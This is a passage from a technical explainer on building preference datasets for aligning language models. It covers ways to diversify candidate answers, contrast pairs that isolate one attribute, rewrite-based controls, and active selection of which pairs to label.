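The win rates look low partly because of ties. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of ties in the table, but it is possible to estimate it from the standard errors they publish, assuming that a tie counts as half a win and that each standard error $s$ comes from the 608 test prompts. If the adapted model wins a share $w$ of comparisons and loses a share $l$, its win rate is $m = 0.5 + (w-l)/2$, and

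$$\frac{w + l}{4} = 608\,s^2 + (m - 0.5)^2.$$

When the 8B model was trained with DPO towards secular-rational values on candidates written together, the win rate was 70.1% (standard error 1.1 points), which implies roughly 43% wins, 3% losses and 54% ties. When the judge saw a difference, it was nearly always in the intended direction. Training on one model's independent answers gave a win rate of 52.8% (standard error 0.5 points), or about 6% wins, under 1% losses and 94% ties. This second training run had barely changed the values in the model's answers, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues observed when they read examples.

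The training runs also differed in the strength of GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the researchers set separately for each run because some models broke down. With weak penalties, models trained towards traditional or survival values on independent answers tended to refuse requests, and some of those trained on PRISM's original answers replied "no" to almost everything. Stronger penalties prevented this but also limited how much the models could learn. In the four cases where the penalty was the same for both datasets that Llama wrote, answers written together still did better, by 6 to 32 points. The penalty settings therefore don't explain the main result, though they may exaggerate it in other rows.

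The win rate measures how strongly an answer expresses a value but not how good the answer is, so it can miss breakdowns. While training the 70B model towards self-expression with DPO, the researchers had to raise the penalty because the model had started counting upwards or repeating itself at the end of its answers.

### One judge in two roles

The same judge chose the preferred answers for training and graded the trained models. Its accuracy on 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand was 85.8% on the secular-rational dimension and 78.3% on the self-expression dimension. These figures include half credit for pairs where either the judge or the researchers, but not both, called a tie.

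Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment doesn't depend on the judge being right. They treat the judge as a rater with some preference and ask whether a model can learn that preference from the data. If training fails when the same judge provides both the labels and the grades, the candidates it compared were probably too similar.

This is a good defence of the negative result. A consistent rater with a single preference should be much easier to learn from than thousands of people who disagree, so a dataset that fails with such a rater is unlikely to succeed with people.

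It is less convincing for the positive result. Suppose the judge counts any mention of family or community as traditional. Candidates written to represent diverse values may contain more such mentions, and the model may learn to add them. The judge would then score its answers as more traditional, even though a person with traditional values might find them hollow. Ruling this out would require people who hold each set of values to compare the adapted models with the originals.

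Zhang and colleagues accept that their positive result is the weaker of the two, mainly because they tested only two value dimensions. They note that sets of responses written together often include values that fit neither dimension, as in the procrastination example, but they did not test whether models can learn those preferences.

### The Community Alignment dataset

The Community Alignment dataset, collected with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons in which a rater picked a favorite from four answers. The 3,603 raters lived in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, almost all in English.

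Raters started with prompts the researchers had prepared and later wrote their own. Each conversation lasted two to four turns. On the first turn, three of the four answers came from a request for diverse values, and the fourth was Llama-3.3-70B's default answer. On later turns, Llama wrote all four together.

The prompt was longer than the one in the experiment. It included instructions to make each answer self-contained and to avoid openings like "As a X" or "From Y perspective", which the short prompt had sometimes produced. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds strange from a chatbot and shows the rater which value the answer is supposed to represent.

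In this dataset, at least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see when opinion is split. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether a person consistently favors the same kind of answer. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which can show whether they picked an answer for its values or its clarity.

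Because the first set includes the default answer, it could show how often people prefer an alternative, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often raters chose the default or what kinds of answers they chose instead. In the five-country survey, people chose the default between 35% and 61% of the time. It would be useful to know whether the range is similar here, where nobody selected the alternatives by hand.

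Even with those figures, the comparison would not be entirely fair. The researchers told the model to keep the default answer short but complete, and gave no such instruction for the other three. If the answers differ in length, raters who like short answers will favor the default whatever its values. The same problem arises when winners and losers come from different models.

The raters are also less varied than one might expect from five countries. All of them had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted to be able to check the raters' explanations. Most had been to university. Of the raters in India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's target mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it for education.

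The prepared prompts leave out some of the topics where people's values differ most. Llama wrote the first drafts and was instructed to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects. The raters' own prompts partly make up for this, because the researchers asked raters to write about something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. But raters generally wrote different prompts, so these conversations are less useful for seeing how people disagree about the same answers.

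Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their learning experiment with the new dataset. They say later work using the dataset will be the most meaningful test of the method. So far, the evidence that models learn more from answers written together comes from an LLM judge's choices.

### Asking for probabilities as well

Zhang and colleagues, a different team, proposed a closely related method called verbalized sampling to counter typicality bias. The user asks for several answers and the probability of each, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", and the model writes the probabilities as ordinary text.

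*Verbalized Sampling* explains the method by comparing the most likely output for each type of prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", it is one particular joke, and a model that has lost its variety will keep telling it. For "Tell 5 jokes about coffee", it is a list of five jokes, which will usually differ from each other because jokes in a list normally do. The paper argues that if the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most likely output approximates the range of answers that the model learned from its original training text.

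In their example, Claude 4 Sonnet kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas, when asked directly for the name of a US state. When they asked it for a probability for each state and averaged ten attempts, the stated probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.12. Using natural logarithms, that is about the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 73–27 split.

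In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting, raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. The team reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety. They found that quality drops when the user asks for too many answers in one request, so they make several moderate-sized requests. To get twenty jokes, for example, a user might make four requests for five jokes each.

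These results show that a model can still produce many of the answers it no longer gives by default. But the method is designed to reproduce the base model's range, which may not be wide enough for preference data. If the base model would write a religious reply to the grief prompt 5% of the time, a list of five that faithfully reproduces its range has only a 23% chance of including one ($1 - 0.95^5$). Asking for diverse values is more direct, because it prompts the model to include answers regardless of how common they are.

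The stated probabilities could still be useful. Suppose the model gives a secular reply a probability of 0.6 and a religious one 0.03. A developer could make sure raters see both, and later check whether they tend to reject low-probability answers. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this, as long as they rank the answers roughly correctly.

### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model reason in writing before it answers. *Verbalized Sampling* includes the prompt "Think step-by-step, then tell a joke" among the methods it compares. Each request still produces one joke, and the model reasons without seeing the jokes from other requests, so it may arrive at the same joke every time.

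Reasoning should help more when the model does it before writing a whole set of answers. The team's combined version asks the model to think step by step and then give several jokes with probabilities. For the grief prompt, a developer could ask the model to work out why people might disagree about what makes a good reply, then write one reply for each position. A religious reply is likely to follow if faith comes up in the reasoning. If faith is missing, the developer can see that before paying anyone to rate the answers.

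A prompt can also ask directly for differing opinions. Hayati and colleagues, cited in the Community Alignment paper, had a model generate opinions that agreed or disagreed with a given statement. This suits a statement such as "abortion is never justifiable", but it is harder to apply to a message like "I'm struggling with a loss", which contains no claim to accept or reject. The model first has to work out what people might disagree about.

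### Personas

A developer can also describe a different persona in each request, usually in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. One request might ask for a reply from a hospital chaplain and another for one from a secular counsellor. The model writes each reply separately, but the replies can still be negatively correlated if the developer uses each persona exactly once.

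Suppose the chaplain persona produces a religious reply 90% of the time and each of three other personas does so 5% of the time. If the developer uses each persona once, $1 - 0.1 \times 0.95^3 \approx 91\%$ of sets contain at least one religious reply. If the developer instead picks a persona at random for each answer, the overall rate of religious replies is the same, 26%, but only 70% of sets contain one. With the default prompt, 18.5% of sets do. Most of the improvement over the default comes from making religious replies more common, and the rest comes from using each persona exactly once.

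Personas give a developer more control than a general request for diverse values, but they cover only the perspectives the developer thinks of. They can also change the style of the answers more than the content, as Schaeffer and colleagues' poet prompt did. A poet persona isn't meant to change values, so this result doesn't show that personas with different beliefs would fail, but it is a reason to check what a persona changes before relying on it.

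### Viewpoints first, then answers

When OpenAI asked the public how its models should behave, it generated the candidate answers in two steps (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). A model first wrote several points of view on what the ideal answer to a prompt would be. A model then wrote answers that simulated those points of view, and the researchers picked four at random to show to participants.

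This has some of the advantages of personas without requiring the developer to invent the characters, and the list of viewpoints is easy to inspect. But choosing from the list at random can undo some of the benefit. If the model lists eight viewpoints and only one is religious, a random four will leave it out half the time. Hitzig and colleagues also don't mention reserving a place for the model's default answer, as Community Alignment does on the first turn, so the rankings can't reliably show whether people prefer an alternative to the default.

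About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt by their own preference. OpenAI explains that they did not directly review the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave. The prompts were synthetic and covered subjects where values matter, such as fairness in hiring. This makes disagreement easier to find but means the results may not apply to everyday requests.

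The study also let participants ask for something that none of the four answers offered. After ranking the answers, they rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The criteria for a prompt about universal basic income include a short history of the idea. A ranking could show that someone wanted this only if one of the answers included it. But participants didn't see the criteria that others added, so the single rating for each of these can't show how many people would agree with it. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote.

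One prompt in the released data asks whether people should stop eating beef. One answer weighs the arguments, one defends personal choice, one defends culinary heritage, and one argues that people "should definitively stop" because cows are sentient. Of the 14 people who ranked these answers, 12 put one of the first two on top, one tied those two for first place, one chose the answer about heritage, and none chose the answer about animal welfare.

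The four candidates differ in both their values and how forcefully they express them, so the rankings can't show which of the two people were rejecting. The animal-welfare answer is the most insistent, and many of the comments from the 14 people object to being told what to do. Someone who cares about cows might have rejected that answer but preferred a gentler one that made the same case.

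## Pairs built to differ in one attribute

A contrast pair is two answers that differ only in one chosen attribute. For example, people may have rejected the animal-welfare answer about beef because of its argument or because of its tone. To find out which, a developer could write a forceful version and a gentle one, with the same facts and conclusion, and ask people which they prefer.

### What the choice shows

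In the weighted-sum model, features that two answers share drop out of the score gap. A contrast pair leaves only one feature, $j$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma(\theta_j\, \Delta\phi_j).$$

If the feature is present (1) or absent (0), and a share $p$ of raters choose the answer that has it, its weight is $\theta_j = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For example, if 80% choose the gentle answer, gentleness has a weight of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The developer doesn't need a list of everything else raters care about.

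However, people who want a gentle answer about beef may want a blunt one about a suspicious mole, so showing a general preference for gentleness requires pairs on many prompts. The weight is also an average, so a weight of 0 can mean either that people are indifferent or that they have firm but opposing preferences.

### When the warmer answer is also longer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether bereaved users like warm replies. Expressing sympathy takes words, so in every pair the developer collects, the warmer reply is also longer. Raters choose it 73% of the time, which means that the weights on warmth and length add up to 1. Warmth could have a weight of 1 and length 0, or the other way round, or raters could love warmth (3) and dislike length (−2). All three possibilities predict 73%.

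More pairs of the same kind won't help. Similarly, Frauen and colleagues point out that if an LLM judge favors long answers, having it judge more examples only makes a biased estimate more precise. The developer has to make warmth and length vary independently, which takes four versions of the reply. The table shows all six pairs of these versions and the choices we would expect if the true weights were 1.5 on warmth and −0.5 on length.

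| Pair | Difference in warmth | Difference in length | Share choosing the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and long, or cool and short | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Warm and short, or cool and long | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Warm and long, or cool and long | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| Warm and short, or cool and short | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| Warm and long, or warm and short | 0 | 1 | 38% |
| Cool and long, or cool and short | 0 | 1 | 38% |

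The original data had only the top row, but adding the second row is enough to separate the weights of warmth and length. The log odds in these two rows are 1 and 2, so warmth has a weight of $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$ and length a weight of $(1-2)/2 = -0.5$. The other four rows are contrast pairs, which measure each weight directly and also show whether the effect of one attribute depends on the other. If warmth won 82% of the time among short replies but only 60% among long ones, a single weight for warmth would be misleading.

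Market researchers use designs like this in conjoint analysis, and economists use them in discrete choice experiments. People choose between, say, phones with different prices, screens and batteries, and the researcher varies these attributes so that no two of them rise and fall together. A full design soon becomes unwieldy, since ten attributes with two levels each give 1,024 versions. Researchers therefore often use a balanced selection. To add religion to the grief example, a developer could write just four replies:

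- warm, long and religious;
- warm, short and secular;
- cool, long and secular;
- cool, short and religious.

Each attribute appears in two of the four replies, and for any two attributes, each combination of present and absent appears once. The four replies fit into one candidate set, and a rater who ranks them provides six comparisons, from which the developer can estimate all three weights. Using only four replies assumes that the attributes don't interact. If raters liked warmth only in long replies, they would appear in this design to like religion.

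A developer cannot change the warmth of a reply without changing its words, so the value of a contrast pair depends on how they make the pair.

### Opposite prompts

An early method was to ask a model for two opposite answers. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used it in *RLCD* to train a model without human labels. The usual way was to draw two answers from the same prompt and have a language model judge them, but the answers were often too similar to judge. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Both answers drawn from the same prompt help the user, and the judge prefers one with 58% probability, for no clear reason.

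Yang and colleagues instead gave the model two versions of the prompt that differed in a short description, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. They kept the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible so that the answers would differ mainly in the intended attribute. With these prompts, one answer warned the user that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, and the other urged them to go ahead. They labelled the answer from the positive prompt as the winner without checking it.

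They used the pairs to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and asked people to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the judge's labels. The two scores in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. When LLaMA-7B also generated the training data, the model trained on pairs from opposite prompts won by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With data from the larger LLaMA-30B, its advantage nearly disappeared, with scores of 4.71 to 4.29 and 4.51 to 4.49, probably because the larger model was better at judging similar answers.

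*RLCD*'s automatic labels can be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand its instructions or write a poor answer by chance, so the positive prompt doesn't guarantee the better answer. A more basic problem for finding out what people want is that the label records what the developer decided in advance. A developer can easily fix this by keeping the opposite prompts and letting people choose between the answers.

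It is harder to be sure that the answers differ in only one way. The model writes each answer from scratch, so the answers also differ in details, length and structure. Although random differences average out over many pairs, systematic ones don't. If the model tends to explain itself at length when it declines to help, the harmless answers will usually be longer, and the developer has the same problem as with warmth and length. The same concern applies to the five-country survey, whose answers at opposite ends of a value dimension also came from separate instructions.

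### Rewriting an answer, and rewriting it back

A model can produce a more closely matched pair by rewriting an existing answer and changing only the chosen attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *RATE* to find out which attributes reward models respond to. They told GPT-4o to change only one attribute, but it also made other changes, such as nearly always correcting typos.

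To see how much this matters, they took film reviews and added typos to those that began with a vowel. They then measured how much beginning with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it should not affect at all. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A researcher who compared these two versions would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points.

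Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the rewritten review to begin with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions were free of typos, so comparing them gave the correct effect, zero. In general, for an answer $y$ that has the attribute, they estimate the effect as

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that removes the attribute ($w = 0$) or adds it ($w = 1$). For an answer without the attribute, they rewrite in the opposite order. As they added typos to more of the words, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

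The method provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add to the score separately from the attribute. Correcting typos fits the first assumption, because GPT-4o does it whichever way it is rewriting. The first assumption would fail if making a 60-word secular reply religious added 20 words about prayer and making it secular again removed them. The two rewrites would still differ by 20 words, so rewriting twice wouldn't separate the effect of religion from that of length.

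Reber and colleagues tested reward models, but a developer can use the same method with human raters. The developer shows them the rewrite and a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, instead of the original and the first rewrite. This is especially useful if the original came from a person or another model, since raters could otherwise be choosing between two writers' styles. The developer should still measure the length of both versions and read a sample of them to catch side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite.

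In real reward models, simply comparing answers with and without an attribute gave much larger estimated effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. Nobody knows the true effects in these models, so this evidence is weaker than that from the vowel test, but it shows that the choice of pairs can greatly change the conclusions.

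### Neutral variants

Researchers can also measure the side effects, or train them away, using pairs in which the chosen attribute stays the same. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* with a method called Crome. They first had a language model list the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrote answers to be better or worse on one of these, and the researchers labelled the better version the winner.

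They expected such rewrites to change other things as well, such as length. They therefore took the same two answers, attached them to an unrelated question, and labelled the result a tie. If a clear explanation of photosynthesis and a muddled one are both offered as answers to a question about tax, neither is any use, and the reward model should not prefer one for being longer. For a pair with a score gap of $\Delta$, the training penalty for a tie is

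$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2 in either direction.

For one of the models tested, accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. Other neutral pairs tested included paraphrases and a rewrite that kept the losing answer's style but matched the winner's content. Every kind of neutral pair worked better than using none.

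In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between an answer's important attributes and its true reward would stay the same if someone else did the labelling. That is reasonable for accuracy but fails for contested values, since no version of the grief reply is "upgraded" on religion for everyone. Using tie labels also means deciding in advance that some differences shouldn't count, even if some people care about them.

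With human raters, the developer can measure the effect of length by showing pairs that differ in length but not in warmth. Suppose a warm, long reply beats a cool, short one 73% of the time, and a long reply beats a short one of equal warmth 62% of the time. The log odds are about 1 and 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for warmth, so half of the apparent preference for warmth was due to length.

### Making one answer worse

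Damaging an answer in a known way is easier than improving it. A developer can delete a step from a proof, insert a false date or remove the part that addresses the question, and be fairly confident which version is better. Crome does this to answers that are already good. Such pairs train a reward model to detect specific faults, and they are cheap because nobody has to be paid to label them.

A developer can also skip the editing and pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. The two answers then differ in overall quality, which combines several attributes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this can work even if the stronger model isn't very strong. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even when it could already write something as good as the better one.

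Geng and colleagues first tested this on the number of sections with bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average. They trained it in several ways, either to imitate answers or, with DPO, to prefer some answers over others.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
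| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one 3-section answer to another | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section answers reduced the number of sections it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer three sections to two increased the number far beyond anything in the training data, until the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversed pairs reduced the number, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect, so the direction of the difference caused the increase.

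Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale, starting from the same partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and the same prompts as Tülu 3, an open chatbot. Tülu 3's developers had built its preference data from the answers of large models and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues instead took every winning answer from a 3-billion-parameter model (Qwen 2.5 3B) and every losing answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without having a judge look at the answers. Training on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 3-billion-parameter model itself averaged only 57.5.

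Even answers much worse than the trained model's own could help. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 45.8, but the trained model's score rose from 57.2 to 59.3 after training on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers were preferred to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

Geng and colleagues suggest why with a simplified model, which represents two teachers and an ideal classifier that is always right as directions in space. A teacher's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the ideal one. If the cosines are −0.1 and −0.4, the teachers' accuracies are about 47% and 37%, both worse than a coin toss. But a student that moves towards the better teacher and away from the worse one moves along the difference between them, which has a component of $-0.1 - (-0.4) = +0.3$ in the ideal direction. The teachers' other mistakes also affect the student's direction, but in a space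 with many dimensions these effects rarely line up with the student's own mistakes. Geng and colleagues prove that for most pairs of teachers, the student improves if it stops training early enough.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the average gap between the paired answers' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer the largest Qwen model's answers over those of the second or third largest made it worse, even though the gap was positive. Geng and colleagues suspect this was because both answers were much better than the trained model's own, and DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely.

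### A gap that everyone agrees about

These pairs make good training data because they show a direction in which answers get better on average, but they contain no information about contested values. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, nobody expressed a preference, because a rule labeled the larger model's response as the better one. The rule was a good one, as GPT-4o agreed with it 80.5% of the time. Hiring people to label the pairs wouldn't have revealed much disagreement either, because nearly everyone prefers a correct and coherent answer. Finding out where people differ requires pairs that vary in attributes people weigh differently.

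A rule like this can create a preference that nobody holds. Suppose the larger model writes a religious reply to the grief prompt 3% of the time and the smaller one does so 8% of the time. In 10,000 pairs, a religious reply would beat a secular one about 276 times and lose to one about 776 times. A reward model whose only feature was religion would learn a weight of $\ln(276/776) \approx -1.03$, as though 74% of raters preferred secular replies. Training can turn such a small difference into a large one, as the bold headings show.

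Strong-against-weak pairs can also be poor data for a reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs, using the same prompts and starting model. One method always preferred the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. With DPO, this method produced the best chatbot of the nine, which gained an average of 0.137 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. It also produced the worst reward model, which gained 0.100 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.278 for random pairs.

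Melikidze and colleagues put this down to a lack of variety, because the same two models supply every pair. That fits the results in *AIR*, where training suffered when one source always won. Recognising the larger model's style is little use to a reward model that has to compare answers from other models. (Other methods in the study also look for large gaps in quality but draw on 30 models. They belong with the choice of which pairs to label.)

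### Testing whether people's criteria predict their choices

A better way to study contested attributes is to ask people what they want, write an answer that provides it, and see whether they prefer that answer. Hitzig and colleagues did this in a follow-up to OpenAI's study. In the original study, participants rated and wrote criteria for good answers, and the researchers combined these into a rubric, or scoring guide, for each prompt. The follow-up tested whether these rubrics could predict choices between new answers.

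It had 982 participants and covered 140 of the prompts. Of the participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297, from 31 countries, were new. For each prompt they ranked three answers:

- the answer that participants had ranked highest in the original study;
- a rubric-conditioned rewrite, in which a language model revised that answer up to three times and worked in one more criterion each time;
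- a rubric-blind rewrite, in which the model revised it the same number of times but aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity.

The rubric-blind rewrite controls for the effect of revision itself. A model that revises a text three times will probably make it clearer, and perhaps longer, whether or not it has seen a rubric, so people who prefer the rubric-conditioned rewrite to the original might simply like the extra polish. Both rewrites go through the same amount of revision, so a preference between them is better evidence about the criteria.

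The researchers scored all three answers against the rubric and checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring answer in each pair. People did so a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rubric predicted choices about equally well for returning participants and for new ones, who had no part in writing its criteria. Accuracy was close to chance when the scores were nearly equal and improved as the gap grew.

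Disagreement among raters limits how far above 60% the rubric's accuracy could go. If raters split 65 to 35 on a pair, a prediction that matches the majority is still wrong for 35% of them. The rubric was better at predicting the group's average ranking, putting about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order.

The 60% figure combines all three pairings, which weakens the control. Some of the correct predictions may come from pairs in which a rewrite beat the original, and raters could have preferred those rewrites for their polish. A separate figure for the comparison between the two rewrites would be more informative. The two rewrites still wouldn't be a strict contrast pair, because the rubric-conditioned rewrite can add three criteria at once. If people liked it, the developer wouldn't know which criterion they liked. Showing raters the versions before and after each revision would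 solve this, but would require more comparisons.

### Finding attributes worth testing

All these methods are limited to attributes the developer already has in mind when building the pair. Someone who has never considered that a bereaved person might want a religious reply won't write one to compare with a secular reply. Contrast pairs are therefore good for measuring preferences the developer already suspects but bad for discovering new ones.

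Crome uses a language model to list the attributes. This works for qualities such as accuracy, but the list may have the same gaps as the model's answers. For example, a model that usually gives secular replies to bereaved people may also leave faith off its list of what makes a good reply.

Raters' explanations, such as those in the Community Alignment dataset, can also suggest attributes to test. For example, many raters might say that they picked a reply because it "didn't preach". But explanations are mostly about the answers the rater saw. Someone who chose among four secular replies may never mention that they wanted a prayer.

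People can ask for something missing if the developer invites them to write their own criteria. After cleaning, Hitzig and colleagues had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. That is roughly 15 per prompt, of which at most six were ready-made, so participants had written about nine. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its criteria include a request for Islamic context that explains why people there practise and accept polygyny, and a request to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it. These requests conflict over religion on a question that seems to be about economics, and a developer who looked only at rankings might not have noticed the conflict.

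How the developer combines the criteria matters too. Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter rubric for each prompt, with up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict with each other. The one for the Senegal prompt contains neither of the requests about religion. They acknowledge that the shorter rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants. Even when they score answers with the full list, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average that only one person rated. This makes sense for predicting what most people will choose, but a developer looking for preferences that the candidates have missed should start with the criteria that conflict and those that only one person thought of.

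Other people may not share one person's criterion. To test the request about Islam, a developer could write two answers with the same economic facts and tone. One would have a short paragraph on the religious background, and the other a paragraph of equal length on another topic, such as the farming calendar, so that length can't explain the choice. If 100 people compared the answers, the developer would know to within about 10 percentage points what share prefer the religious context.

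## Choosing which pairs to label

Writing two matched answers and asking 100 people to compare them is practical for one criterion on one prompt. For most prompts, a developer has a pool of ready-made answers and money for one or two labels. A pool of 30 answers contains 435 possible pairs, so the developer has to decide which pair a rater sees. They can pick one at random or use active selection, which means using the labels they already have to guess which pair would teach them the most.

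### How much one label can teach

A label is informative about a weight only if raters would choose differently under different values of that weight. Fisher information puts a number on this. Suppose two answers differ in one attribute by an amount $d$, the attribute has weight $\theta$, and a share $p = \sigma(\theta d)$ of raters choose the answer with more of it. The Fisher information of one label is

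$$I = d^2\,p(1-p).$$

After $n$ labels on such pairs, the standard error of the estimated weight is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, so doubling the information per pair halves the number of labels needed for the same precision. The table assumes a weight of 1.

| Difference $d$ | Share choosing the answer with more | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
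| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 2,030 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | about 950 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | about 1,420 |

A larger difference makes the choice depend more on the weight, which raises $d^2$. But it also makes the choice easier to predict, which lowers $p(1-p)$, and the developer learns little from a label they could have predicted. Information peaks at 0.44 when $d$ is about 2.4 and 92% of raters choose the same answer. The best difference depends on the weight, which the developer is trying to estimate, so they usually work in rounds and use the current estimate to choose the next batch.

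With several attributes, the information in a label becomes a matrix, $p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, where $\Delta\phi$ lists the differences between the two answers. Two nearly identical replies split raters 50–50, but the label carries almost no information because every entry of $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero. With the weights from the example of warmth and length, 1.5 and −0.5, raters also split 50–50 when one reply is a step warmer and three steps longer than the other, since the score gap is $1.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = 0$. This label is very informative because the differences are large and $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25. Many such labels would show that one step of warmth offsets three steps of extra length, but separating the two weights would take a few pairs that differ only in warmth, as in the earlier example.

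A developer who looks for pairs where the predicted chance of either answer being chosen is near 50% will therefore find some of the best pairs and some of the worst, so they also need to check that the two answers differ.

### Measuring a reward model's uncertainty

Many selection rules require an estimate of how far off a reward model's score might be. Melikidze and colleagues get this estimate from an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task. Their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, uses an existing reward model of 4 billion parameters, kept frozen, to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Twenty small networks, called heads, each learn to turn that list into a score. The average of the twenty scores is the answer's estimated score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty that fades over time keeps each one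 near its starting point so that they don't all learn the same solution. After every 64 prompts, the heads train again on the labels collected so far.

Suppose the heads give these estimates for four replies to the grief prompt, with a range of one standard deviation on either side.

| Reply | Estimated score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
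| D | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is C and D, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 23% to 96%. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random score from each reply's range and takes the highest-scoring one, then repeats this until a different reply wins, so it picks A and B. MaxMinLCB, a more cautious rule, also picks A and B. DTS and MaxMinLCB keep comparing strong options with each other to find the strongest. All three rules come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of learning which of several options is best from comparisons between them.

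Melikidze and colleagues added two rules of their own that favor pairs with large gaps in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's. Here that pair is A and D, with a gap of $2.2 - (-1.7) = 3.9$. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) makes one random draw to find a winner and another to find a loser, so it pairs A or B with C or D.

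The ensemble can miss uncertainty about values because all twenty heads take the same frozen list of numbers as input. If that list is nearly the same for a religious and a secular reply, the heads will give the two replies nearly the same score, and their agreement will be mistaken for certainty.

### Near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that whether a pair needs another label depends on where its range lies as well as how wide it is. Suppose the score gap for one pair is somewhere between 1 and 5, and for another between −0.6 and 1.0. The first range is much wider, but it is entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which answer most raters prefer. They don't know this for the second pair, because its range includes zero. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated gap from half the width of the range and label the pair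 with the highest result. With each gap estimated at the midpoint of its range, the first pair gets $2 - 3 = -1$ and the second $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the second goes to the rater.

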